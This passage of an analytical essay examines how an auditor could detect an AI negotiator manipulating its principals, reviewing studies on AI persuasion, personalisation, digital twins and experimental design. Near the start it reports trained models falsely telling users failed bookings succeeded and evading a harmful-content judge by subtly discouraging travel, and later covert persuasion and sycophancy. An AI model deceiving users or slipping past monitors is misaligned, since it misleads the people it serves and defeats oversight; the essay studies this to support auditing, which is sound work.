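The auditor's problem is finding the conversations with susceptible principals. If 2 percent of principals are susceptible, a random sample of 50 logs has a 36 percent chance of including none of theirs, and a sample of 100 still has a 13 percent chance. Invented test customers may not trigger the manipulation. An auditor with every log and an AI to read them could compare how the negotiator treats different people.

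Reading everything works less well when the behaviour is subtle. In another setting, the booking system returned an error when the model tried to book tickets for users, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. When Williams and colleagues used a judge to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the model instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. A judge can easily mistake that for helpful advice.

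### The dispute over personalisation

Knowing more about Ben helps the negotiator only if it can use that knowledge to influence him. There is a long-running dispute about whether AI can personalise persuasion in this way.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites four studies by Matz and colleagues in which messages that ChatGPT wrote to match people's psychological profiles did better than messages that weren't personalised. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites an experiment by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro, Gallotti and West with 900 participants. When GPT-4 had personal information, its success rate was 64.4 percent, and its odds of persuading someone were 81.2 percent higher than those of a human without such information. These two figures look like the same result, since 64.4 to 35.6 is about 1.81 to 1. The comparison changes both the persuader and the information,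 so it can't show how much the information contributed.

The largest experiments found a much smaller effect from personalisation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), 76,977 people in the UK talked about politics with one of 19 language models. The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. They put the participant's initial opinion and reasons into the prompt, trained models on conversations that included such data along with demographics, and trained a separate model to choose the reply most likely to persuade that participant. On average, personalisation moved people an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than 1 point. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points.

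The 0.43 figure is relevant to the modelling gap because it measures what personal data adds beyond a conversation with someone. The models without that data could still adapt to whatever the participant typed. An auditor with full logs would have the conversation but lack the personal data, which seems to add little for political opinions.

However, personalisation would produce the same average of 0.43 points if it moved everyone slightly or if it moved one person in fifty by 21.5 points and nobody else. The second pattern would disappoint a political campaign, but it would be worse than the first for an auditor, because it is the pattern that Williams and colleagues produced in training.

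Research from 2026 has not settled the dispute. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of donation appeals. Personalised messages raised more than generic ones only in the second study, and messages personalised for the wrong kind of person did worst in both. A negotiator with a poor model of the recipient may therefore do better to ignore it. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that findings conflict because researchers personalise messages using different information, from demographics to political preferences. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that personalisation still needs systematic testing.

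Matz and the marketing researcher Jacob Teeny remain optimistic about the technique. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), Teeny argues that demographics may be too broad to be useful and that chat histories could reveal much more, because people confide in chatbots. But Teeny says that fully personalised influence has not arrived.

A capable persuader seems to do slightly better on average with a general profile of the recipient than with a strong generic message. This is weak evidence about Ben's case, because none of these experiments told the AI about a painful episode from someone's past. They also measured opinions and donations, but a negotiator can gain from knowing when to stop improving its offer, even if it never changes anyone's mind.

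### Outperforming expert persuaders

AI has already passed human experts at persuasion in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., June 2026) reported four experiments with 6,923 people. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people's views on policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. The debaters had helped choose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for a conversation with a canvasser.

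The AI's advantage over expert debaters seems to come from making more checkable claims rather than from understanding people better. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasiveness between the groups they compared. Human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

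The AI had instructions to persuade with information, so the experiments don't show what it could have achieved by studying each person. They do show that a system can be a superhuman persuader without a superhuman model of the recipient. Making many claims may even substitute for such a model. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that more claims may raise the chance that a listener meets the argument they are most receptive to. A negotiator that knew nothing about Ben could give him 37 reasons to sign, and one of them might happen to play on his fear. An auditor can count the reasons and check whether they are true. This is worth doing because participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was inaccurate.

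The effects on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, but that would help Ben little because he signed a contract the same day.

Some researchers doubt that AI influence will matter as much as these results suggest. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that the hard part of persuasion outside the laboratory is getting someone's attention. A negotiator already has Ben's attention, because he has to read its messages to get a deal.

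Replication Index's *Is Subliminal Manipulation Really the Threat?* disputes the idea that AI negotiators could influence people through cues they never consciously notice. Some of the best-known evidence for unconscious influence came from a study in which words associated with old age supposedly made people walk more slowly, but a later team failed to reproduce the result. An older review found a correlation of only 0.059 between subliminal advertising and what consumers chose. Replication Index considers open, personalised persuasion the likelier danger. This criticism doesn't affect the argument about Ana and Ben, because Ben read and understood the sentence and could have quoted it afterwards.

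### An auditor with the same abilities

The auditor can use an equally capable AI to close whatever part of the gap comes from the negotiator drawing better inferences from the same evidence. The reader in Alavi and Nozari's experiment estimated a spending limit without special access. An AI auditor can also take its time, compare thousands of logs, and consider what happened after each message.

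An equally capable auditor would still lack the negotiator's file. Cosentino and colleagues come closest to testing how much that matters. They ran the same model with and without a ranked list of the other side's priorities in negotiations over a car. By the middle of the negotiation, buyers with the list were right about those priorities roughly 70 percent of the time. Buyers without it did better than chance but clearly worse than those with it, so equal ability did not make up for the missing information. However, these agents were negotiating rather than auditing, and their accuracy score depended on which priorities they mentioned in their reasoning.

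The informed side didn't reliably benefit from the list, though, and sellers did worse with it. When only the seller had it, the seller's average score fell from 0.446 to 0.402, while the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719, on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is ideal. The informed sellers mostly used the list to give buyers what they wanted.

An equally capable auditor may also lack the negotiator's experience of what persuades people. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicted how much each possible reply would change a person's belief. The AI then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.32 points to the persuasiveness of open models, but less than 1 point on average for the leading commercial models. A log of such a conversation contains the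 replies the AI sent, but not the rejected drafts or the predictions used to rank them. An auditor running the same underlying model would have to get the drafts and predictions from the company, or find a way to read the negotiator's internal representation of the person.

### How much depends on superhuman ability

Studies show that current systems can infer personal details from ordinary text, learn to single out susceptible users in simulations, and persuade more effectively than human experts. None shows an AI predicting one person's reaction to one sentence much better than a careful auditor with the same log. In the PUPPET experiment, even models with the full transcripts predicted individual belief shifts poorly, so the claim that a negotiator could foresee Ben's reaction from his wording alone goes beyond the current evidence.

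More intelligence would also help an auditor only up to a point. In the example with the failed sales, suppose a superhuman reader could identify half of the people who kept quiet about theirs. An auditor with that reader would be wrong about 18 recipients in 100 instead of 22, while an ordinary auditor with the company's file would be wrong about only 14. As models improve, the negotiator and the auditor can both infer more from the same transcript, and the remaining difference between them increasingly comes from access to other information. The gap in ability would grow only if negotiators improved and auditors did not, for instance because a regulator relied on human readers or could not afford the best models.

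The third step therefore doesn't require a superhuman negotiator. A human salesperson who had read the company's file would also have a better idea than the auditor of what the three towns would mean to Ben. But a salesperson has time to study only a few people that closely, while an AI negotiator can do it for every town on the river.

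## What an auditor would need to know about each principal

To judge how the sentence about the three towns affected Ben, an auditor would need a recipient model of him containing seven kinds of fact. The auditor could find some of these facts in a letter at the council office, but others are known only to Ben and true only for an afternoon. Each helps the auditor decide between two readings of the same message, and the table lists the most decisive first.

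| Fact about Ben | The two readings it separates | How an auditor could get it | How soon it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The sentence made him sign, or he would have signed anyway | See what similar representatives decide after a neutral briefing | With every new offer |
| Beliefs about the deal, the lease and Ana's town | It scared someone whose estimate was sound, or it corrected someone too hopeful | Ask him before and during the talks | Within one conversation |
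| Earlier messages and outside information | The sentence changed his mind, or other news did | Read the logs and ask what else he heard | At the next message or phone call |
| Interests and the least he should accept | It cost his town a better deal, or it kept the town out of a gamble it couldn't afford | Get the lease offer, the council's accounts and a valuation | In months, or when the lease offer expires |
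| How he weighs evidence | He gave a vivid story too much weight, or about the right weight | Set him test questions with known answers | Over years, though it can vary by subject |
| Emotional state when the message arrived | Fear crowded out the lease, or he read the sentence calmly | Ask him straight away | In minutes or hours |
| Trust in the negotiator and dependence on it | He took the sentence as advice, or as a buyer's sales talk | Ask him, and look for requests for advice in the log | In days or weeks, as the talks go on |

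### Why the baseline and beliefs come first

Nobody can observe what Ben would have done without the sentence, because he did read it. An auditor can look at what similar representatives decide after a neutral briefing, but few of them will have been through a failed sale. The auditor can instead calculate the baseline from what Ben believed beforehand and how strong the evidence really was. The correct posterior of 0.39 given earlier came from this calculation.

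The auditor needs Ben's starting belief for that calculation. A move from 0.3 to 0.63 is a fourfold rise in Ben's odds, so an auditor who has both ratings can work out, without testing him for bias, that he gave the sentence too much weight.

The auditor also needs to know what Ben believes about Ana. If he thinks her town has already signed and the company now needs less water from him, holding out will look worse to him. The auditor can check Ana's log to see whether he is right, and Ben's log to see whether the negotiator let him think so.

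An auditor's record of what a principal believes can quickly go out of date. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate a belief after every message they got from GPT-5. About half barely changed their ratings. The rest shifted substantially early on and then drifted partly back. So if Ben reported a belief that morning, his report could be badly wrong by the negotiator's second message.

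Information from outside the chat can reverse the verdict. Suppose a colleague phoned Ben during the chat, in a call the log doesn't record, and told him that the irrigation district had fallen behind on its payments. If this news had a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, then together with the sentence's 1.5 it would justify a fourfold rise in his odds. Ben's ratings would still be 0.3 and then 0.63, but he would have made no mistake.

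Ben's interests determine whether a misjudgement harmed him. The threshold of 0.5 for signing assumed that both mistakes were equally bad. If the town is so short of money that waiting too long would be twice as bad as signing too early, it should sign at any probability above one third. A representative who updated correctly to 0.39 would then sign, just as Ben did. Ben would still have been left with a false belief by the sentence, but he would have made the same choice after a fair presentation.

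The auditor should also distinguish the least Ben *should* accept from the least he *would* accept, which economists call a seller's reservation price. If Ben is frightened, his reservation price may be very low, so a deal above it could still be far worse for his town than the lease.

### Facts that explain a misjudgement

How Ben weighs evidence, how he felt and how much he trusted the negotiator are lower in the table because they mostly explain a misjudgement that the other facts already reveal. An auditor needs them far more when predicting the effect of the next message.

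They still matter for the present message in one respect. Ben might have overrated the sentence because he misread "three towns" as "thirteen", in which case nothing exploited his fear. To tell whether he misread or panicked, the auditor has to know something about his state at the time. Hindsight may distort his answer if the auditor asks weeks later, and asking during the chat may calm him down or put him on his guard. The auditor can look up the failed sale, but not whether the memory of it troubled him that afternoon.

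Trust is hard to predict because it depends on both sides. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) cites speed-dating research by Joel, Eastwick and Finkel in which the largest share of the variation in desire was specific to the pair, and questionnaires filled in beforehand could not predict that share. Bargaining differs from dating, but the result is reason to doubt that a general questionnaire on trust would show how much Ben would trust this particular negotiator.

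The ranking of these facts also depends on how manipulation is defined. If it is defined as hidden influence, what Ben noticed about his own fear matters most. If it is defined as pressure, his dependence on the negotiator matters most. Under definitions that consider only the sender's view, an auditor needs none of these facts.

### Simulating a person from an interview

An auditor can't question every principal after every message, so it would be convenient to build a recipient model once and question that instead. Researchers call such a model a digital twin. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a twin as a model built from one person's real responses that has to answer new questions as that person would. Researchers usually put the responses into a language model's prompt and ask the model to play the person.

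The best-known attempt is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions, and a language model then answered survey questions in their place. The main early result was that the simulations matched people's answers 85 percent as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. That is only about 10 points higher than the score from always guessing the most common answer.

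Park and colleagues have since rerun the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, so the remaining errors aren't due to an outdated model. They also had participants play economic games for real money, deciding how much to share, contribute or entrust to someone else.

| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers matched | Average error in the games, on a 0 to 1 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, or average choice | 59.3% | 0.28 |
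| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

Given a person's interview and survey answers, the model closed about two thirds of the gap between a blind guess and the person's own consistency in answering. Much of this accuracy doesn't require the full two-hour interview. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80 percent of each transcript, the match between the model's answers and the person's fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent.

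In the games, though, the extra information did not improve the simulations' predictions. They were about as accurate as guessing the average choice for everyone, partly because the simulations' choices were closer to maximising earnings than real people's are. Games about sharing and trust are the part of this research closest to Ben's negotiation, so his twin might describe his politics well and still get his bargaining wrong.

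### What larger tests of digital twins found

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested digital twins on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. The twins were built from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset in which more than 2,000 people each answered over 500 questions about themselves. The twins' accuracy was 0.748 out of 1, compared with 0.746 for twins with only demographic information and 0.734 for the language model with no personal information. Within each outcome, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged 0.197, so the twins captured about 4 percent of the variation between people.

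One of the 19 studies measured something close to what an auditor wants to know. In it, 1,001 people rated their support for a universal basic income from 0 to 100, wrote an argument for the other side and rated their support again. They moved an average of 6.17 points towards the other side, but individuals varied a lot (the standard deviation was 14.80). Their twins moved an average of 2.80 points, with a standard deviation of only 2.43. Slightly different instructions may explain part of the gap between the averages. But the twins moved by similar small amounts, so Ana's and Ben's twins would probably have reacted alike.

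Twins also tend to correctly answer factual questions that the people they represent get wrong. When Peng and colleagues asked what various hotel, rental and ticket fees were for, people picked the right definition 52 percent of the time and twins 99.9 percent of the time. If a negotiator misled Ben about water law, his twin might identify the claim as misleading, and an auditor who relied on the twin would then clear the message.

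The two research groups disagree about how closely a twin resembles the person it represents. Peng and colleagues found that twins with full profiles answered more like the bare language model than like the people they represented. Park and colleagues found the opposite. Their fullest simulations agreed with the person 73 percent of the time and with a simulation that had no personal information 64 percent of the time. Some of this difference may come from the newer model, and some from the closer match between what Park's participants had talked about and what the survey asked.

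Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, offer evidence for the second explanation. They took people's answers in four public datasets and subtracted the average answer to each question, which left only what distinguished one person from another. In all four, predicting the average answer for everyone beat the language model's individual predictions. In one dataset, people answered the same questions again about four weeks later, and 61 percent of the variation in these personal differences persisted, so random answering doesn't explain the result.

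Most of what persisted was specific to the question. Someone may like jazz more than most people do and coriander less, and a general profile predicts neither. The language model recovered about 10 percent of this question-specific part, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 percent. The model did best on questions about support for policies, where the profile was relevant. It recovered about a quarter of the question-specific part on those questions and under 1 percent on the rest.

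An auditor with ten minutes of Ben's time should therefore ask him about this sale, the lease and the last sale rather than give him a personality test. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) similarly found that people's past behaviour predicted their later privacy choices better than their general attitudes to privacy did.

### Predicting a reaction to one message

It also helps to know how the principal reacted to similar messages in the past. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) used ratings of anti-smoking messages by 301 young smokers. Each digital twin was a language model given one smoker's profile and ratings of seven messages, which it used to predict that smoker's ratings of three more. The best twins matched 45 to 49 percent of the ratings exactly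 on a five-point scale. Without the seven earlier ratings, no model got above 39 percent.

That is a real improvement, but the twins still missed more than half the time. The smokers were also rating how good or helpful a message seemed, and Ben might have called the sentence about the three towns very helpful.

Judging whether an argument changed someone's mind is harder. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge any reply that changes it. Eight language models each played the person who wrote a post and decided whether a reply would change that person's view. They were wrong 41 to 46 percent of the time, where random guessing would be wrong 50 percent of the time. The best was GPT-5.5, which newer models have overtaken.

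The models also gave less weight to emotional appeals than people did, and more weight to signs of credibility. An auditor's model with the same tendency would underestimate how much fear affected Ben.

### Accuracy for groups

Models predict groups much better than individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a system that got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3 percent of the time. Across the five experiments Park and colleagues simulated, the predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.92 but were typically about five times too large. For a typical outcome in the Peng study, the twins' average answer was about as accurate as the average answer of ten real people.

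Even at the group level, AI estimates of public opinion tend to stereotype people and understate how much they disagree, according to studies described by the Pew Research Center.

A model's good score on groups is no evidence that it can tell individuals apart. A model that predicted the average answer for every town representative would get the group average right, and its typical error for individuals might also be small. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about personality questionnaires, where models with low average error often made predictions close to those they would have made for anyone.

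### How accurate a forecast would have to be

Suppose an auditor's model forecasts that the sentence will raise Ben's rating by 10 points out of 100. In the PUPPET experiment, the best predictor that Shen and colleagues tested had a typical error of about 20 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, 95 percent of actual shifts fall within 1.96 × 20, or about 39 points, of the forecast. Ben's shift could then be anything from a fall of 29 points to a rise of 49, so the auditor couldn't tell whether the sentence made him more worried or less.

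A larger forecast doesn't solve the problem. Even if the model correctly forecast Ben's rise of 33 points, the range would run from −6 to 72. That includes the 9 points that the evidence justified, so the auditor still couldn't rule out that Ben had reacted as he should.

The typical error would have to fall to about 12 points before a forecast of 33 ruled out a shift of 9, and to about 5 before a forecast rise of 10 established that there was any rise at all. Errors that small may be impossible for many questions, because people's answers vary for no lasting reason. Ahn and colleagues attribute 39 percent of the variation in personal differences to such noise. If the differences have a standard deviation of 25 points, the noise alone has one of about 16. This is a rough guide, because answers probably vary less within an hour than over four weeks.

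By asking Ben before and after the chat, the auditor could measure what he came to believe instead of forecasting it. The auditor would still have to estimate the baseline, and a twin's errors would affect that estimate.

Average shifts are much easier to estimate than individual ones. If the errors are independent, the range for the average shift over 100 conversations is about plus or minus 4 points. So an auditor with today's tools could show that a negotiator moves town representatives 10 points too far on average, but not whether it misled Ben. Consistent bias in the forecasts wouldn't average out, so the auditor would have to correct for it by testing the model on people whose reactions are known.

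### Consent and privacy

Park and colleagues' project shows what collecting such information properly can involve. The researchers worked with their university's ethics board for over six months. They paid each participant $60 for the interview and first round of questions, and another $30 for the repeat. They also warned participants that complete anonymity was hard to achieve and that future models might infer more from the interviews than current ones could. Participants may withdraw at any time, and the researchers promised to honour data deletion requests for 25 years.

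Those participants had little to lose by saying no. If the water company made an interview with the auditor a condition of doing business, Ben could refuse only by giving up the deal. He also can't consent for everyone involved. An honest account of the failed sale would include what his council colleagues did, and the lowest price his town can accept isn't his alone to reveal.

A recipient model may also be more accurate for some principals than for others. In the Peng study, twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. Park and colleagues found that these gaps shrank when the model had both an interview and survey answers. An auditor who used profiles based on less data might therefore protect a wealthy town's lawyer better than a farmer who represents a village.

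### Asking negotiators for their secrets

Each side in a negotiation has good reason to hide its limit from everybody, a difficulty that survey research doesn't have. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) models bargaining in which neither side can see the other's reservation price and each has to infer it from offers and messages. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, instructs AI buyers to work out the other side's hidden characteristics and never to reveal their own limit.

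Suppose the company would pay up to $10 million for Ben's water, and the lease makes any price below $6 million a bad deal for his town. If neither side knows the other's limit, they might settle near $8 million. If the auditor leaked Ben's limit, the company could offer $6.1 million and refuse to go higher, which would cost the town about $1.9 million.

Ben also has a reason to mislead the auditor. If he reports a minimum of $9 million, a settlement at $8 million looks like exploitation, and he has grounds for a complaint if he later regrets the deal. So the auditor can't rely on his word alone and would want to see the lease offer and an independent valuation, which are also confidential but harder to exaggerate.

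### A file that a manipulator would want

A complete recipient model of Ben would list what he fears, what he wrongly believes, whom he trusts and the least he could accept. An auditor would use it to check whether a given sentence would frighten him, but anyone else who had it could test a thousand sentences on it and send him the one it predicted would frighten him most. Hackenburg and colleagues chose the AI's replies in much the same way in their 2025 experiments.

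Current twins predict individual reactions so poorly that this search would often pick the wrong sentence. Cosentino and colleagues found that AI negotiators don't reliably benefit from good information either. But the raw facts in the file are dangerous even without a model, because anyone can use the $6 million figure.

Information can also leak through the auditor's verdicts. Suppose the auditor checks each message before it reaches Ben and blocks those that would exploit him. If it passes a sentence about falling prices but blocks the one about towns that held out, the negotiator learns something about Ben's fears without seeing the file. Holding back all verdicts until the talks end would prevent this, but then the auditor couldn't protect Ben before he signed.

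### Who could hold the model

One remedy is to give each principal a separate auditor who is bound by confidentiality, much as a lawyer is. Ben's auditor would know about the lease and the failed sale, read only Ben's log and report a verdict without the facts behind it. Nobody would hold the files of all the towns, so a single leak would do less damage. With AI auditors, the extra cost might be modest.

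But someone still has to compare the conversations to catch staggered plans and contradictory explanations. A central auditor could do this with access to all the logs, without seeing the private files. It could also test the personal auditors with messages whose effects are known, because an auditor who works for Ben may be inclined to call every hard bargain manipulation.

Alternatively, Ben could keep the model on his own computer, where it would read incoming messages and warn him when one seemed likely to set off a reaction he would regret. The privacy personas study offers a possible design, intended as groundwork for personal privacy assistants. Its system condenses survey data into a short written profile, which cuts the text the language model has to process by 80 to 95 percent while still predicting people's choices well. Ben could read such a profile, correct it and delete it when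 the deal was done.

Predicting fear is harder than predicting privacy choices, though, and an assistant that is wrong about Ben could talk him out of good deals. It would also be another system that influences him, so he would have to trust whoever made it. And a regulator couldn't rely on its warnings as evidence without seeing the profile, so the problem of disclosure would remain.

A more modest arrangement would use a sealed record instead of a model of Ben's mind. Before the talks, Ben would give a third party a record of the lease offer, the council's valuation and his own estimate of the chance that waiting would hurt. The third party would open it only if someone disputed the deal, and would destroy it after a fixed period. The record would preserve his starting belief and the evidence of his town's interests before the negotiator could influence either, and it would leave out his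 history and fears. However, it would help only if someone raised a dispute, and Anthropic's market experiment suggests that people may not notice a bad deal. A regulator could also open a random sample of the records, if the principals had agreed to this in advance.

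## Measuring a message's effect on the principal

An auditor can measure how far Ben's belief moved, rather than predict it, by asking for his estimate before and after the talks. The two estimates don't show why his belief moved or how far it should have moved.

### Ratings, comparison groups and follow-ups

The simplest design is to ask someone the same question before and after the message, but beliefs drift on their own, and being asked can change them too. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of how conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, notes that participants in the original experiments explained their evidence for a theory before they first rated it. Explaining a belief can expose gaps in it, so the first rating may depend on whether people explain before or after giving it. An auditor who asked Ben to justify his estimate before writing it down might make him doubt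 it before the negotiator sent any messages.

A comparison group helps with both problems. Researchers randomly assign people to the conversation under test or to an alternative, such as neutral information, a chat about something else, or no conversation. Drift and the influence of the questions should be about the same in both groups, so the difference between the groups' average shifts is the effect of the conversation.

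The measured effect of a message depends on the baseline it is compared with. A comparison with silence includes the effect of any useful information the negotiator gave, while a comparison with a fair briefing isolates the effect of how the negotiator selected and worded that information.

*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports an experiment with spoken conversations in which people who didn't talk to an AI gave almost the same opinions both times they were asked (correlation 0.94). When beliefs are that stable, a large shift after a conversation is unlikely to be chance. Ben's belief about a live deal is probably less stable, because offers and news keep arriving.

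Researchers can also ask again weeks later. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained after a month. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that about a third lasted that long in the United States. A follow-up could show whether Ben was still alarmed after the talks ended. But people forget good arguments as well as bad ones, so fading isn't a sign of manipulation.

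In another design, researchers tell people everything the system was trying to do and ask whether they stand by their decision, so the principal who was influenced also judges the influence.

An auditor should record decisions as well as beliefs, whatever the design. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both, because research on attitudes alone reveals little about behaviour if effects on the two are uncorrelated. It found sizable effects on what people did.

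### One person and one decision

The number of people an experiment needs in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the belief shifts and δ is the average effect the auditor wants to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on warning people about manipulation, used a standard deviation of about 22 points from the PUPPET data to plan its sample. At that value, detecting an average effect of 5 points takes 304 people per group. An auditor who counted signatures instead would need about 356 per group to detect a rise from 30 to 40 percent in the share of people who sign.

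Ben's rating could have risen by 33 points without any bias. Suppose that a fair briefing leaves the average rating unchanged, and that individual shifts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 22 points. Ben's rise is then 1.5 standard deviations, and about 67 people in every 1,000 would rise at least that far after a fair briefing. The earlier estimate that bias caused 24 of his 33 points depends on his two ratings being exact and on nothing else having changed his mind.

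Asking Ben more often would reduce the error in his ratings, but it wouldn't show what he would have believed without the sentence. Doctors sometimes test a drug on a single patient by starting and stopping it several times, but that method wouldn't work here because Ben can't unread the sentence and he signs only once.

A large experiment doesn't identify the people a message harmed either. Suppose the sentence pushes 30 percent of town representatives 24 points too far and leaves the others alone. The average effect is 7.2 points, which an experiment with about 165 people per group would probably detect. The standard deviation would also rise from 22 to 24.6, a hint that some people react much more than others. Confirming that rise would take roughly 630 people per group, and neither result would show whether Ben was among the 30 percent.

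The auditor could limit the study to representatives who have been through a failed sale. If one in five has, filling two groups of 304 would require finding 3,040 representatives, far more than one river has.

### Testing on similar people first

Before a company deploys an AI negotiator, a tester can have it bargain with hundreds of recruited people and compare them with others who get a fair briefing. The tester can then estimate the negotiator's average effect on what people believe and whether they sign, compare two versions, and check whether it affects farmers more than lawyers.

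Tailoring makes it harder to apply such results to real principals. In the example above, a trial of the sentence on randomly chosen representatives shows an average effect of 7.2 points. If the negotiator sends the sentence only to the 30 percent who overreact, its average effect on recipients is 24 points. The sentence may also never appear in the trial, because the company has no file on the recruits that could mention a failed sale.

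An auditor with some control over delivery can avoid this problem. After the negotiator chooses a message for a particular principal, the auditor randomly assigns that principal to receive either the message or a neutral statement. The comparison then includes only people the negotiator selected, so the targeting no longer dilutes the effect. Detecting an effect of 24 points would take only about 14 people per group.

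If the negotiator writes a different sentence for everyone, the auditor can instead randomise whether it gets the principal's file. Half the principals would bargain with a negotiator that has their background, and half with one that doesn't. The difference between the groups would measure the average effect of tailoring. It wouldn't settle Ben's case, and the company would have to let the auditor intervene in real negotiations.

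Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose testing without new participants. They studied recommender systems, which decide what people see in a feed. They trained a model on records of what users saw and chose, then used it to simulate how those users' preferences would develop under a different recommender. The model's estimates were almost as good as those made with the true rules of user behaviour. But the users were simulated too, and models predict real individuals much less well.

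Results from volunteers may not carry over to real deals. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power AI shows in studies hasn't appeared outside them. A volunteer with no town to answer for may give in more easily than Ben, which would overstate a message's effect on him, or may feel none of his fear, which would understate it.

### Large effects and unfair ones

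Even a precise estimate of a message's effect doesn't show that the influence was manipulative. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another group had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation.

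The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. An auditor who ranked the two by effect would condemn the open conversation. But the covert chatbot hid its purpose from its users, which most people would find more objectionable.

Small effects are also easy to miss. An auditor using only people's final ratings would need about 13,600 people per group to detect an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with about 120 per group to detect the effect of the open conversation. Adjusting for earlier ratings would reduce both numbers.

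Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. That is less reassuring for Ben, who has to keep talking to the water company's negotiator to get terms. Everything the negotiator writes is about the deal, whereas the covert chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up.

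A message can have a large effect and be legitimate. In *Just the Facts*, an AI that supplied facts without trying to persuade anyone reduced conspiracy beliefs by 11.6 points.

Effects are more informative when one choice is clearly wrong. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people choose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund cut that share by almost 30 points. Nobody had a good reason to choose the worse fund, so the second result measures harm without any assumption about people's tastes.

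Ben's choice isn't so simple, because the sale brings money now and the lease lets the town keep the rights. But a tester could write two water contracts that differ only in price, tell the negotiator to promote the worse one, and count how many volunteers take it. This would show whether the negotiator can lead people into a clear mistake, but not whether it does so by lying, frightening them or leaving something out.

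### A standard for how far beliefs should move

Most decisions have no option that is worse for everyone, so an auditor needs some other standard. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as its standard. In these polls, a representative sample of citizens give their opinions, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts and then give their opinions again. People who disagree about what citizens should conclude may still accept this as a fair way to change opinions.

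The experiment covered 65 policy proposals from four earlier deliberative polls. It assigned each of 4,088 Americans to one of six AI models, and about three quarters of them discussed the proposals with it. The rest discussed travel, because many of the proposals were about chatbots and merely using one might change people's views. Average changes of opinion correlated positively with the changes in the polls among those who discussed the proposals, but not among those who discussed travel.

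The match was incomplete, because deliberation had brought people's views slightly closer together, while views spread slightly further apart after the AI conversations. The difference in spread from the travel group fell just short of statistical significance. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on a 10-point scale in the polls and didn't measurably change after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear.

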